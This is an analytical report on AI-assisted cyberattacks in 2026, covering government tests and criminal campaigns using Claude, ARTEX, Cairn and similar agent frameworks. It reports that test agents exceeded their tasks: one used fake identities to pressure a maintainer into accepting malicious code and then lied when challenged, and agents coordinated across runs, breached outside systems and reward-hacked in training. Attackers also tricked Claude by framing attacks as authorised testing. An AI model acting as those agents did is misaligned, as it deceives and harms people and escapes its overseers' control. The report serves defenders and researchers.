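In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then used several fake identities it had created to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When another user publicly called the code malicious, the agent denied it and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, while replacing the code with a new harmful version, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos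 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One recipient became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

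Here, the agent decided to deceive someone, chose the person and changed its story when challenged, whereas in the phishing experiments researchers picked the recipients and told the software to deceive them. These parts of spear phishing take a criminal the most thought. But the attempt failed against a person used to checking strangers' code, and there were too few attempts to show how often an agent would succeed with an ordinary office worker.

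It is also unclear whether the agent believed its targets were real. In its recorded reasoning, the agent considered it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the site that hosted the project. But iTnews reports that the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise, and AISI describes the evidence as mixed. If the agent thought it was in a scenario, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real, though the maintainer would have been harmed either way.

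The table can't give a reliable rate for each model because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity that began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time.

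### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. The attack on the open-source project in AISI's test also targeted a software supply chain, trying to reach victims through code they trust, but it did not get past the maintainer.

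California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face intrusion.

The Hugging Face case doesn't fit some people's suspicion that the companies were showing off, since the victim announced the intrusion and went to the police before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. A headline listed in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* includes the question "Real worry or marketing?" about Anthropic's disclosure. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who wondered whether AISI's incidents were a stunt.

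AISI has since looked for the same behaviour in a simulation. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). OpenAI's classifiers were again switched off. The increase may reflect greater skill rather than a greater inclination to exceed the task, because GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger hacker and so more likely to complete an attack it starts.

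### Faulty tests or a tendency to exceed the task

One explanation for the incidents is that the tests were badly set up. If so, agents should misbehave mostly when a task is broken and the usual safeguards are missing, and largely stop when the task is solvable and the rules are clear. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. A mistake in some of AISI's instructions also led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules.

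OpenAI's follow-up test is the most direct evidence for this explanation. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with Codex's scaffold and standing instructions. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so it is hard to say how many incidents would remain across millions of ordinary jobs.

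Alternatively, training may have left the models with a tendency to exceed their task whenever that helps them finish it. If so, agents should also do this when a legitimate solution exists, when the instructions forbid it, and when the work has nothing to do with hacking. All three have happened. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they could have solved the task as intended. Agents in ExploitGym exceeded their task even though the instructions said that only the specified flaw counted. In May, an OpenAI agent that was filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files and tried to break through an internal service to reach them.

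OpenAI also reports that a likely cause is that some agents earned rewards for cheating during training, including one that accessed a hidden reference program and copied it into its answer. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. This is good evidence for a learned tendency, but outsiders have not checked it because METR's investigation did not cover the training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause.

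The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Training seems to have made the models prone to go beyond their task, and impossible tasks and weak barriers created the conditions for them to do so. Each party to the lawsuit stresses one explanation. Bonta blames OpenAI's culture and testing conditions and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, though he also alleges in his complaint that the models cheat and ignore instructions. OpenAI describes the problem as industry-wide.

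If faulty tests were the whole cause, ordinary safeguards and clear instructions would be nearly enough for a company that uses agents. If the agents also tend to behave this way, some risk remains in any long and difficult job. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a problem.

A criminal needs this tendency less, because he can tell an agent to attack. The protective instructions that worked so well in OpenAI's follow-up test wouldn't restrain him, because he could leave them out by building his own scaffold. But he might lose control of which systems the agent attacks. An agent sent against one firm could break into its suppliers or customers on the way, just as OpenAI's agents used other organisations' accounts and servers to reach Hugging Face.

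## Attack campaigns run through commercial AI services

Criminals and spies have been using commercial AI models to attack organisations since at least 2025, and AI companies and security firms have published a number of cases. Most of these involve Anthropic's model Claude. Attackers may prefer Claude because it is good at coding, but Anthropic also published several of the cases itself, and it can only see how people use Claude.

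### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case is a September 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions."

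The attackers built their own scaffold around Claude Code and falsely told Claude the work was authorised security testing. The scaffold divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and gave them to separate agents. It also recorded progress, so the attackers could pause a campaign and resume it days later.

Humans chose the targets. After the agents had mapped a target and found a weakness, a person decided whether to exploit it. People also approved the use of stolen logins to reach other systems and decided which data to take and keep. In one example, agents spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, agents spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on that work.

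Anthropic estimates from the speed, number and pattern of requests that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work, and the figure depends heavily on that. In the two examples, the human contributed about 3 to 5 per cent of the total time, assuming that the shortest reviews went with the shortest jobs. The human share of requests would be lower still, because at peak the agents made several per second. Counting important decisions instead would give humans a much larger share. It's unclear whether the estimate includes building the scaffold.

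Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Many security specialists were unimpressed, and *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains why. The main reason is that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of the attackers' servers) that let other organisations check whether the same group attacked them. Murray also thinks it unsurprising that a coding agent can do much of an intruder's work, since coding and intrusion have a lot in common. He suggests that Claude's false reports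 may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a cyber espionage campaign. A critic quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* misread this as a success rate, asking why models give attackers what they want 90 per cent of the time when ordinary users get much worse results.

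Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see the case, because it sells AI and uses the report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence. But it also admits that spies used Claude for some time before it noticed, and it includes details that make Claude look unreliable.

Critics also object that the attackers used ordinary tools. Anthropic itself reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing software and wrote code mostly to connect those tools to Claude. The techniques were old, but an attacker who can run them against many targets at once still saves a lot of labour.

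Later evidence answers some of these criticisms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists server addresses, domains and other indicators for several newer campaigns, though not for GTG-1002. Other companies have found attackers using Claude in similar ways. According to HEAL Security, analysts at the security company Dragos reviewed more than 350 files and logs from the servers of attackers who broke into the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The analysts found that Claude was the attackers' main tool for planning the intrusion and writing malicious code.

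These cases make Anthropic's general description of GTG-1002 more believable, but they don't confirm its particular claims. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80 to 90 per cent estimate without its logs. Anthropic also gave no evidence for naming the Chinese state as the sponsor, and in its 2026 report it called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". MITRE says only that the group is likely linked to China.

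### Phishing and malware run by agents

Anthropic's 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a guide to typical misuse.

One campaign is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, a group already known from public reporting. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations that the group had planned to attack, scanned or actively attacked, so some may never have been breached. Most of the targets were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, think tanks and companies that make military drones.

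Agents ran much of the phishing. They researched and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. The group usually abused a genuine sign-in process for cloud email so that victims gave the attackers access to their accounts. It obtained mail records this way from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

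GTG-20006 is evidence that an agent can set up and maintain this kind of infrastructure, at least with a skilled operator. The phishing experiments on volunteers and university staff did not test this. Anthropic doesn't report how many people received GTG-20006's emails or what share responded, so the case provides little evidence about whether AI made the messages more persuasive.

The group also used agents to maintain its malware. The agents checked whether security products had started to detect it and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Attackers have always done this, but each new detection used to take up programmers' time. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker can now rebuild malware faster than defenders can respond, though it adds "at least in theory" and gives no timings. Security products may still detect a rebuilt program by what it does once it is running.

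The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also took the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days analysing it. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel guest WiFi and used their systems to send malware to guests. Microsoft described this hotel method in a separate report in July 2026. That report supports part of Anthropic's account, but not its claims about the role of AI.

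Despite the automation, a human operator chose every target. But some routine jobs, such as renewing stolen access and copying victims' cloud storage, ran on a schedule with nobody involved.

### Fast theft and extortion

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several groups of criminals that it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Most of the intrusions began with compromised credentials. One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. A second system collected access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub. The two systems supplied the logins for most of the confirmed breaches linked to this operator. The app search used a conventional scanning tool, so the number of credentials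 it found isn't in itself a measure of what AI can do.

AI mattered more after the criminals had broken in. They gave an agent a general goal, such as finding customer data, and let it explore the system, write programs and keep trying until it was done. Often the operator didn't understand the victim's systems and left the details to the agent. In one case, the criminals broke into a software provider and used its systems to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also took, in about 34 hours, more than 2,100 sets of access tokens covering over 40 organisations. Anthropic reports that agents did nearly all of the work.

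Other breaches were faster. One attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. At another company, bulk data theft began within hours of the first access. Anthropic has no comparison with similar criminals working without AI, and a thief with a powerful stolen login can move quickly without it. Either way, defenders may have only hours to react.

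The largest reported theft was from a technology provider. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay. At an airline, the attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but they may not have copied them all. At an energy company, they claimed they could control car chargers in customers' homes.

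Another case comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In the second quarter of 2026, criminals who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to create a team of agents. According to CyberInsider, the agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials and fixed errors as they went. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attackers obtained thousands of credentials in under six hours.

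Press accounts differ on whether those six hours include the original break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* suggests they do, while CyberInsider counts only building and launching the operation. Google's phrase, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, is "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours", which fits either reading. It is also unclear from the number of credentials how many still worked or whether anyone used them.

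### Attackers with limited skill

In early 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries. These devices are firewalls that many companies also use for remote access. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) dates the campaign from 11 January to 18 February, an average of about 15 devices a day. Some organisations owned several of the devices, so there were fewer victims than devices.

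The attackers looked for device login pages that owners had left open to the internet and tried common passwords on accounts without multi-factor authentication. They didn't exploit any flaw in the devices. They then used information from the devices to enter some of the networks behind them. In several organisations, they took the complete database of account credentials. They also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before a ransomware attack.

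AI wrote most of the attackers' tools and planned the attacks. The attackers used at least two commercial models. They once gave a model the layout and passwords of a victim's network and asked how to get further in. But a human ran the attack tools, so the AI's role was closer to giving advice and programming help than to carrying out an intrusion as an agent.

The attackers got stuck when a network didn't match the AI's plan. They couldn't fix exploits that failed, and they noted repeated failures against patched software and closed connections. When they met good defences, they moved on to easier targets, which is sensible for an attacker with hundreds of possible victims. So ordinary precautions protected many organisations, though perhaps only while easier targets were available.

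More recent cases suggest that agents can make up for some of this lack of skill. CrowdStrike, a security company, described four attackers who were active between May and August 2026. The best-known attacked healthcare organisations in Argentina. According to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, this attacker used two Claude Code agents, a "Supervisor" that chose the next step from a prewritten attack plan and an "Executor" that carried it out.

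The attacker stole medical records from at least one organisation. Infobae's *Hoy el peligro real de la IA no es Terminator* (2026) reports that the attacker used AI agents to enter the systems of at least 15 organisations, but kv.by reports only that the attacker targeted that many. It is therefore uncertain whether all 15 were breached.

The least skilled of the four attackers was in Indonesia and had only a basic knowledge of security. The attacker gave Claude Code 819 "skills", files of instructions for particular tasks, taken from public collections. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) reports that this was enough to get into government and private systems, although the attacker sometimes had to push the model to keep trying.

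The Indonesian attacker may have got as far as they did because an agent can recover from errors like those that stopped the FortiGate attackers, but the systems may also have been badly protected. CrowdStrike concludes more broadly, but with only moderate confidence, that agents are making basic intrusion available to almost anyone.

### A zero-day exploit probably made with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers, but only for attackers who already had a valid login. Several criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack. Google may have prevented the attack by finding the exploit first and working with the software's maker.

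Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit had the tidy layout and explanatory comments typical of AI-written programs, along with a severity score that the model had apparently invented. The flaw was also of a kind that language models are good at finding. The developer had added an exception that contradicted the program's security rule, and conventional scanning tools tend to miss such errors because they don't crash the program.

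The evidence that AI wrote the code is stronger than the evidence that it discovered the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code, and the result would look much the same. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its model, Gemini, so it presumably had no record of their conversations with the AI.

Anthropic reports that in the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, then used the exploit to break into at least four sites. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the activist found the flaw. It also describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose agents searched around the clock for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of the group's systems produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some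 may not be real, but the group confirmed several flaws in one security product in its own lab.

### The cases compared

| Case | Human role | AI role | Way in | Outcome | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chose targets and approved key steps | Did an estimated 80–90% of tactical work | Software flaws, then stolen logins | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | Anthropic |
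| GTG-20006 | Chose targets and refined instructions | Ran phishing infrastructure, rebuilt malware and carried out parts of intrusions | Mainly phishing for access to cloud email | Mail records from at least eight organisations, drone technology and identity records | Anthropic; Microsoft for the hotel method |
| GTG-50014 | Set general goals and made extortion demands | Explored systems and extracted data | Mostly compromised credentials | More than a terabyte from one company; data on about 200 customers of another | Anthropic |
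| FortiGate | Ran the attack tools | Planned attacks and wrote tools | Weak passwords on exposed login pages | More than 600 devices compromised | AWS, from the attackers' files |
| Mandiant | Set up the agents | Scanned for weaknesses and collected credentials | Not stated in the press accounts | Thousands of credentials in under six hours | Google, as reported by SiliconANGLE and others |
| AI-made zero-day | Planned a mass attack | Probably helped find the flaw and write the exploit | Two-factor bypass, with a valid login | Google may have stopped it before use | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
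| Argentine healthcare | Set the attack plan | Chose and carried out the steps | Not stated in the press accounts | At least 15 targets; medical records stolen from at least one | CrowdStrike, as reported by kv.by and others |

Even in the most automated operations that Anthropic describes, people usually chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. More automation didn't always mean more harm. In several of the most serious breaches, a human directed every step. Automation mainly let one person or a small group attack more organisations at once.

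The success rates are hard to compare. The activist who exploited WordPress got into at least 14 of 42 targets, while GTG-1002 got into a handful out of about 30. But GTG-1002 went after major companies and government agencies, which probably had better defences. A "target" can also mean anything from a name on a list to an organisation that an agent attacked for days.

### What an AI company can see

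An AI company has an unusually close view of an attack that runs on its model. It receives the agent's requests and, because tool results go back to the model, much of what the agent finds. Anthropic could tell that GTG-1002's agents were analysing stolen data because they took in far more text than they wrote. A company may also notice an attack while the attackers are still preparing it, before any victim could.

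But the logs can be misleading about results. If an agent falsely claims to have found a working password, the log will still contain that claim. The company also can't see what people do elsewhere, such as selling stolen data or handing access to colleagues. Anthropic believes that GTG-1002 passed its access on to other teams, but has only indirect evidence for this.

Attackers also hide who they are. Google Threat Intelligence Group found China-linked groups using or trying to use tools that create accounts automatically or pool accounts from several AI companies. Others use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, and a criminal linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activity appears to come from the key's owner, who also pays for it. Banning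 the account cuts off an honest customer, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, and points to the extra safeguards on them. Those safeguards may be the reason, but Anthropic may also have failed to detect misuse. The attackers it caught used less capable models, so their results don't show what a criminal could do with the most powerful ones.

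Security firms miss different kinds of attacks. AWS and CrowdStrike learned so much because the attackers had left their files on publicly accessible servers. More careful attackers, who are probably also more skilled, don't make that mistake. Mandiant mostly learns about break-ins from organisations that noticed them and asked for help.

Some attackers also spread their work across several models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) describes an attacker who ran ARTEX, an open-source attack tool, mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also ran Claude Code sessions on two other companies' models, GLM and Grok, and asked Claude for help finding places to sell the stolen data. No single AI company could have seen the whole operation. Claude Code files on an attacker's server therefore don't prove that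 the attack ran on Claude, or that Anthropic had a chance to notice it.

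## Attack campaigns run with freely available agent frameworks

The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 had to build their own scaffold around it. By the autumn of 2026, attackers could instead download an agent framework meant for authorised penetration testing. The best known is ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) lists six groups that Microsoft has seen using it, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for spying on American telephone companies, and two North Korean groups.

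### A scaffold that works with any model

ARTEX is a harness that gives a language model a command shell, a planner and a shared record of what the agents have discovered, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. It contains no AI model, so the user supplies one. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, or to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. Much of the software for running open-weight models at home uses that interface.

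According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, an ARTEX user sets the targets, and one model turns the assignment into objectives that the software can check. Planner and worker agents pursue these objectives, and a reporter agent writes up the results with steps to reproduce them. Professional testers need that write-up for their clients, but it is just as useful to an intruder. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, which relies on existing testing tools.

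Because the scaffold and the model are separate, removing one leaves the other usable. If an AI company closes an attacker's account, the attacker can connect ARTEX to another company's model and continue, probably with the agents' notes on the target intact. If the developer withdraws ARTEX, every downloaded copy still works. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers doesn't need the cooperation of an AI company or the developer.

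Open-source agent frameworks are harder to suppress than some earlier attack tools. Criminals have long misused Cobalt Strike, a penetration-testing product sold by the security company Fortra. According to ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor*, daily malicious use fell by 80 per cent after Fortra and Microsoft acted against more than 200 domains. Nobody has comparable control over an open-source framework once others have copied it. The same article describes Villager, a Chinese-developed framework from July 2025 that ran on a DeepSeek model and had more than 10,000 downloads, though legitimate testers probably made some of those.

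Anthropic expects scaffolding to become what sets dangerous attackers apart. The 2025 espionage group used no more techniques than some medium-risk attackers, but it had an agent that could chain them together. If Anthropic is right, free frameworks make the capability that set that campaign apart available to many other groups.

### ARTEX from its release to the FBI alert

Attackers were using such frameworks before ARTEX existed. In June, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published testimony about a suspected Chinese group that had used a multi-agent penetration-testing framework against Asian technology firms. In July, a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, and attackers had started using it by August, according to an FBI alert issued on 13 November.

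Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, saying it was meant for authorised security testing. Others had already copied it by then. NDTV Profit, citing the alert, reports that ARTEX still circulates through archived copies, modified versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. On 24 November, the security company Infrawatch reported more than 130 variants. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, says ARTEX began as a personal project of one of its product leads. ThreatBook claimed ownership in November and began selling access to ARTEX PRO. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

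The FBI also cites more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles that anyone could find on the internet in early November. These consoles are the web pages where users control the agents. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* attributes the figure to the security company Censys. The count may not match the number of attackers, because some consoles may belong to legitimate testers and careful attackers keep theirs hidden.

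Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the consoles that attackers controlled. According to the FBI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, this is because the models are capable and fairly cheap, and have no "observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing." Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but they were evidently good enough for these attacks.

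According to the FBI, some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In October, Microsoft had already given the same figure for one group, so the FBI may have been describing the same intrusions. Microsoft also described a case where an agent searched GitHub for exposed credentials and was taking data from a victim's store of secrets five minutes later. Here too, a working credential let the agent skip most of the difficult steps.

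The FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals, staff apps and old services. This fits the prediction by Carlini and colleagues that AI would make obscure software worth attacking. By default, ARTEX does not hide its activity, and its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. The NCSC says that agent frameworks in general "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later ones may be stealthier.

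### The South Korean thefts

The attacker who ran ARTEX alongside Claude Code stole customer data from South Korean financial firms between late September and early October. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CrowdStrike traced all the attacks to one internet address. CrowdStrike believes, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and was motivated by money. The attacker got into one bank through a service that let brokers check the progress of loan applications, and into another through a system that supported employees working on mobile devices.

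Shinhan Bank reported that its breach affected 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000. The FBI puts the total for South Korean financial institutions at about 67,000, so any other firms would account for only about 2,000. iAfrica attributes the 67,000 to Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana banks and doesn't mention Yegaram, so its list is probably incomplete. CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many firms the attacker breached.

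iAfrica also reports a separate case in which police arrested seven members of a South Korean gang over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. One person can appear in many records, so this number isn't comparable with the 67,000 people in the bank thefts. If the allegations are correct, a local gang used the same free software as Chinese and North Korean spies.

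### How many ConnectWise customers the attackers reached

ConnectWise is an American company that sells software to firms that manage computers for smaller businesses. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365. To do this, it signs in to each customer's tenant (the customer's separate part of Microsoft 365) with its own credential and broad permissions. In October, attackers obtained this credential. According to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026), the credential worked in every tenant whose administrator had approved the service. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state.

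Press accounts disagree about the result, even when they describe the same FBI alert. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the theft "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, while NDTV Profit describes attempted sign-ins. Microsoft said the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to that many tenants, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. The number of tenants the attackers entered comes from Huntress, a security company that monitors small and medium-sized businesses, and ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* gives Huntress's later counts.

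| What the number measures | Tenants | Whose count |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted sign-ins | More than 2,250 | Microsoft |
| Sign-in activity from the attackers' address | Almost 1,000 | Huntress, by 19 October |
| Successful sign-ins | More than 300 | Huntress, by 19 October |
| Confirmed unauthorised sign-ins | 162 | Huntress, by 16 October |
| New credentials planted for later use | 2 | Huntress, among tenants it monitored |

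The best estimate is therefore that the attackers signed in to at least 300 tenants. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* calls these organisations compromised, which is fair if it means the attackers had access. But Microsoft says a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean they read or copied anything. ConnectWise can't see into its customers' tenants, so it doesn't know whether they did. Neither company's figures show how many customers lost data.

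It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. Microsoft says ARTEX sped up the scanning, the password guessing and the abuse of the stolen app credentials. The password guessing failed completely. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the group made more than 151,000 attempts on 327 accounts, and account lockouts stopped almost 98 per cent of this activity. The stolen credential worked, but an ordinary script could have made the sign-ins. Huntress found that they went through the tenants in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, like "a script working from a target list."

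In Microsoft's detailed figures, the failed password guessing on 11 October peaked at 2,900 attempts a minute, four days before the main sweep through the tenants. Many reports also repeat this figure as the rate at which the attackers tried to sign in to the tenants, but the sign-ins with stolen credentials that Microsoft describes were much slower, at a little over 200 in just under four minutes.

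### Espionage with ARTEX and similar frameworks

A campaign by Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group, is better evidence of what ARTEX adds, because CrowdStrike recovered records of the agents' work. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American makers of semiconductors and weapons.

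CrowdStrike's written report confirms that the group was active inside nine of these organisations, where it installed a backdoor. But the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger number is an estimate that outsiders can't check. It combines confirmed cases with those where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

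A person was still directing the agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an intrusion at a Greek government body, where the operator gave the agent a file taken from the body's mail server in 2022, containing keys that probably nobody had changed since. The agent used them to read mailboxes, found remote access settings in a sent email, and entered the internal network with another key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. The agent couldn't have found the stolen material by searching, but it worked out how to use what the operator supplied. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* links this case to a breach of the Greek foreign ministry, but CrowdStrike doesn't name the victim.

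The main gain was in volume. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a human intruder typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of an agent's commands may be wasted, so it doesn't necessarily get 40 times as much done. In one intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices AISI paid when it tested models on The Last Ones, that would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus. These are rough estimates, since prices depend on how much of the text is repeated. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* adds that the group may have cut its costs by running models itself.

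Kaspersky, a security company, investigated Chinese-speaking attackers who used another framework, CyberStrikeAI, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. They broke into one network by hand, explored it for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed a program that took commands from the agent, which spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, the attackers spread to other machines, stole credentials and exported a database in less than an hour. The model ran on the attackers' own server, so the program on the victim's machine contained no AI for a virus scanner to find.

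There is less evidence on PentAGI, another open-source framework. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that Google tracked an attacker who used a customised version between late August and early October to research organisations in Asia and scan them for flaws. It does not report any break-ins from that operation. Google has also found attackers using HexStrike AI, which connects models to more than 150 security tools.

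### A hundred websites for about $5,000

Cairn is a general framework for solving problems with AI agents, and its author says it was not designed for hacking. Beginning around 2 October, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen Cairn installations that attackers had left exposed, and he could watch the agents at work. One user stole credit card data and another tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. The busiest user, a Chinese speaker, had been attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan since 25 September.

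NDTV, which carried Reuters' account, reports that this attacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100. The instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens. From these rounded figures:

- the success rate was about 100 / 1,200, or 8 per cent
- each attempted site cost about $5,000 / 1,200, or $4
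- each breach cost about $5,000 / 100, or $50.

The last figure also follows from the cost formula, as $4.17 divided by 0.083 is $50. At that cost, the attacker could afford to fail at 11 sites out of 12. But the $5,000 is an estimate of token costs, and it leaves out servers, the attacker's time and the work of turning access into money. It also depends on which models the agents used, and Fagerland could say only that the campaign appeared to mix DeepSeek with Claude Code.

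Reuters says that successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* gives 23 hours as the average time per site, including sites the agents failed to breach. Reuters's version is more reliable because it had Fagerland's report and reviewed the attacker's Cairn activity itself. If the agents gave up sooner on most failed sites, the successful attacks probably used more than $4 of tokens each and the failed ones less.

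Few victims have confirmed the breaches. Deere, the farm equipment maker, told Reuters it had dealt with the incident and had no indication that the attacker had seen sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attack hit a separate site that held only product support information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged breaches. The engine maker Cummins said only that it was investigating a report about a site run by an outside supplier, and the other victims did not respond. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker took.

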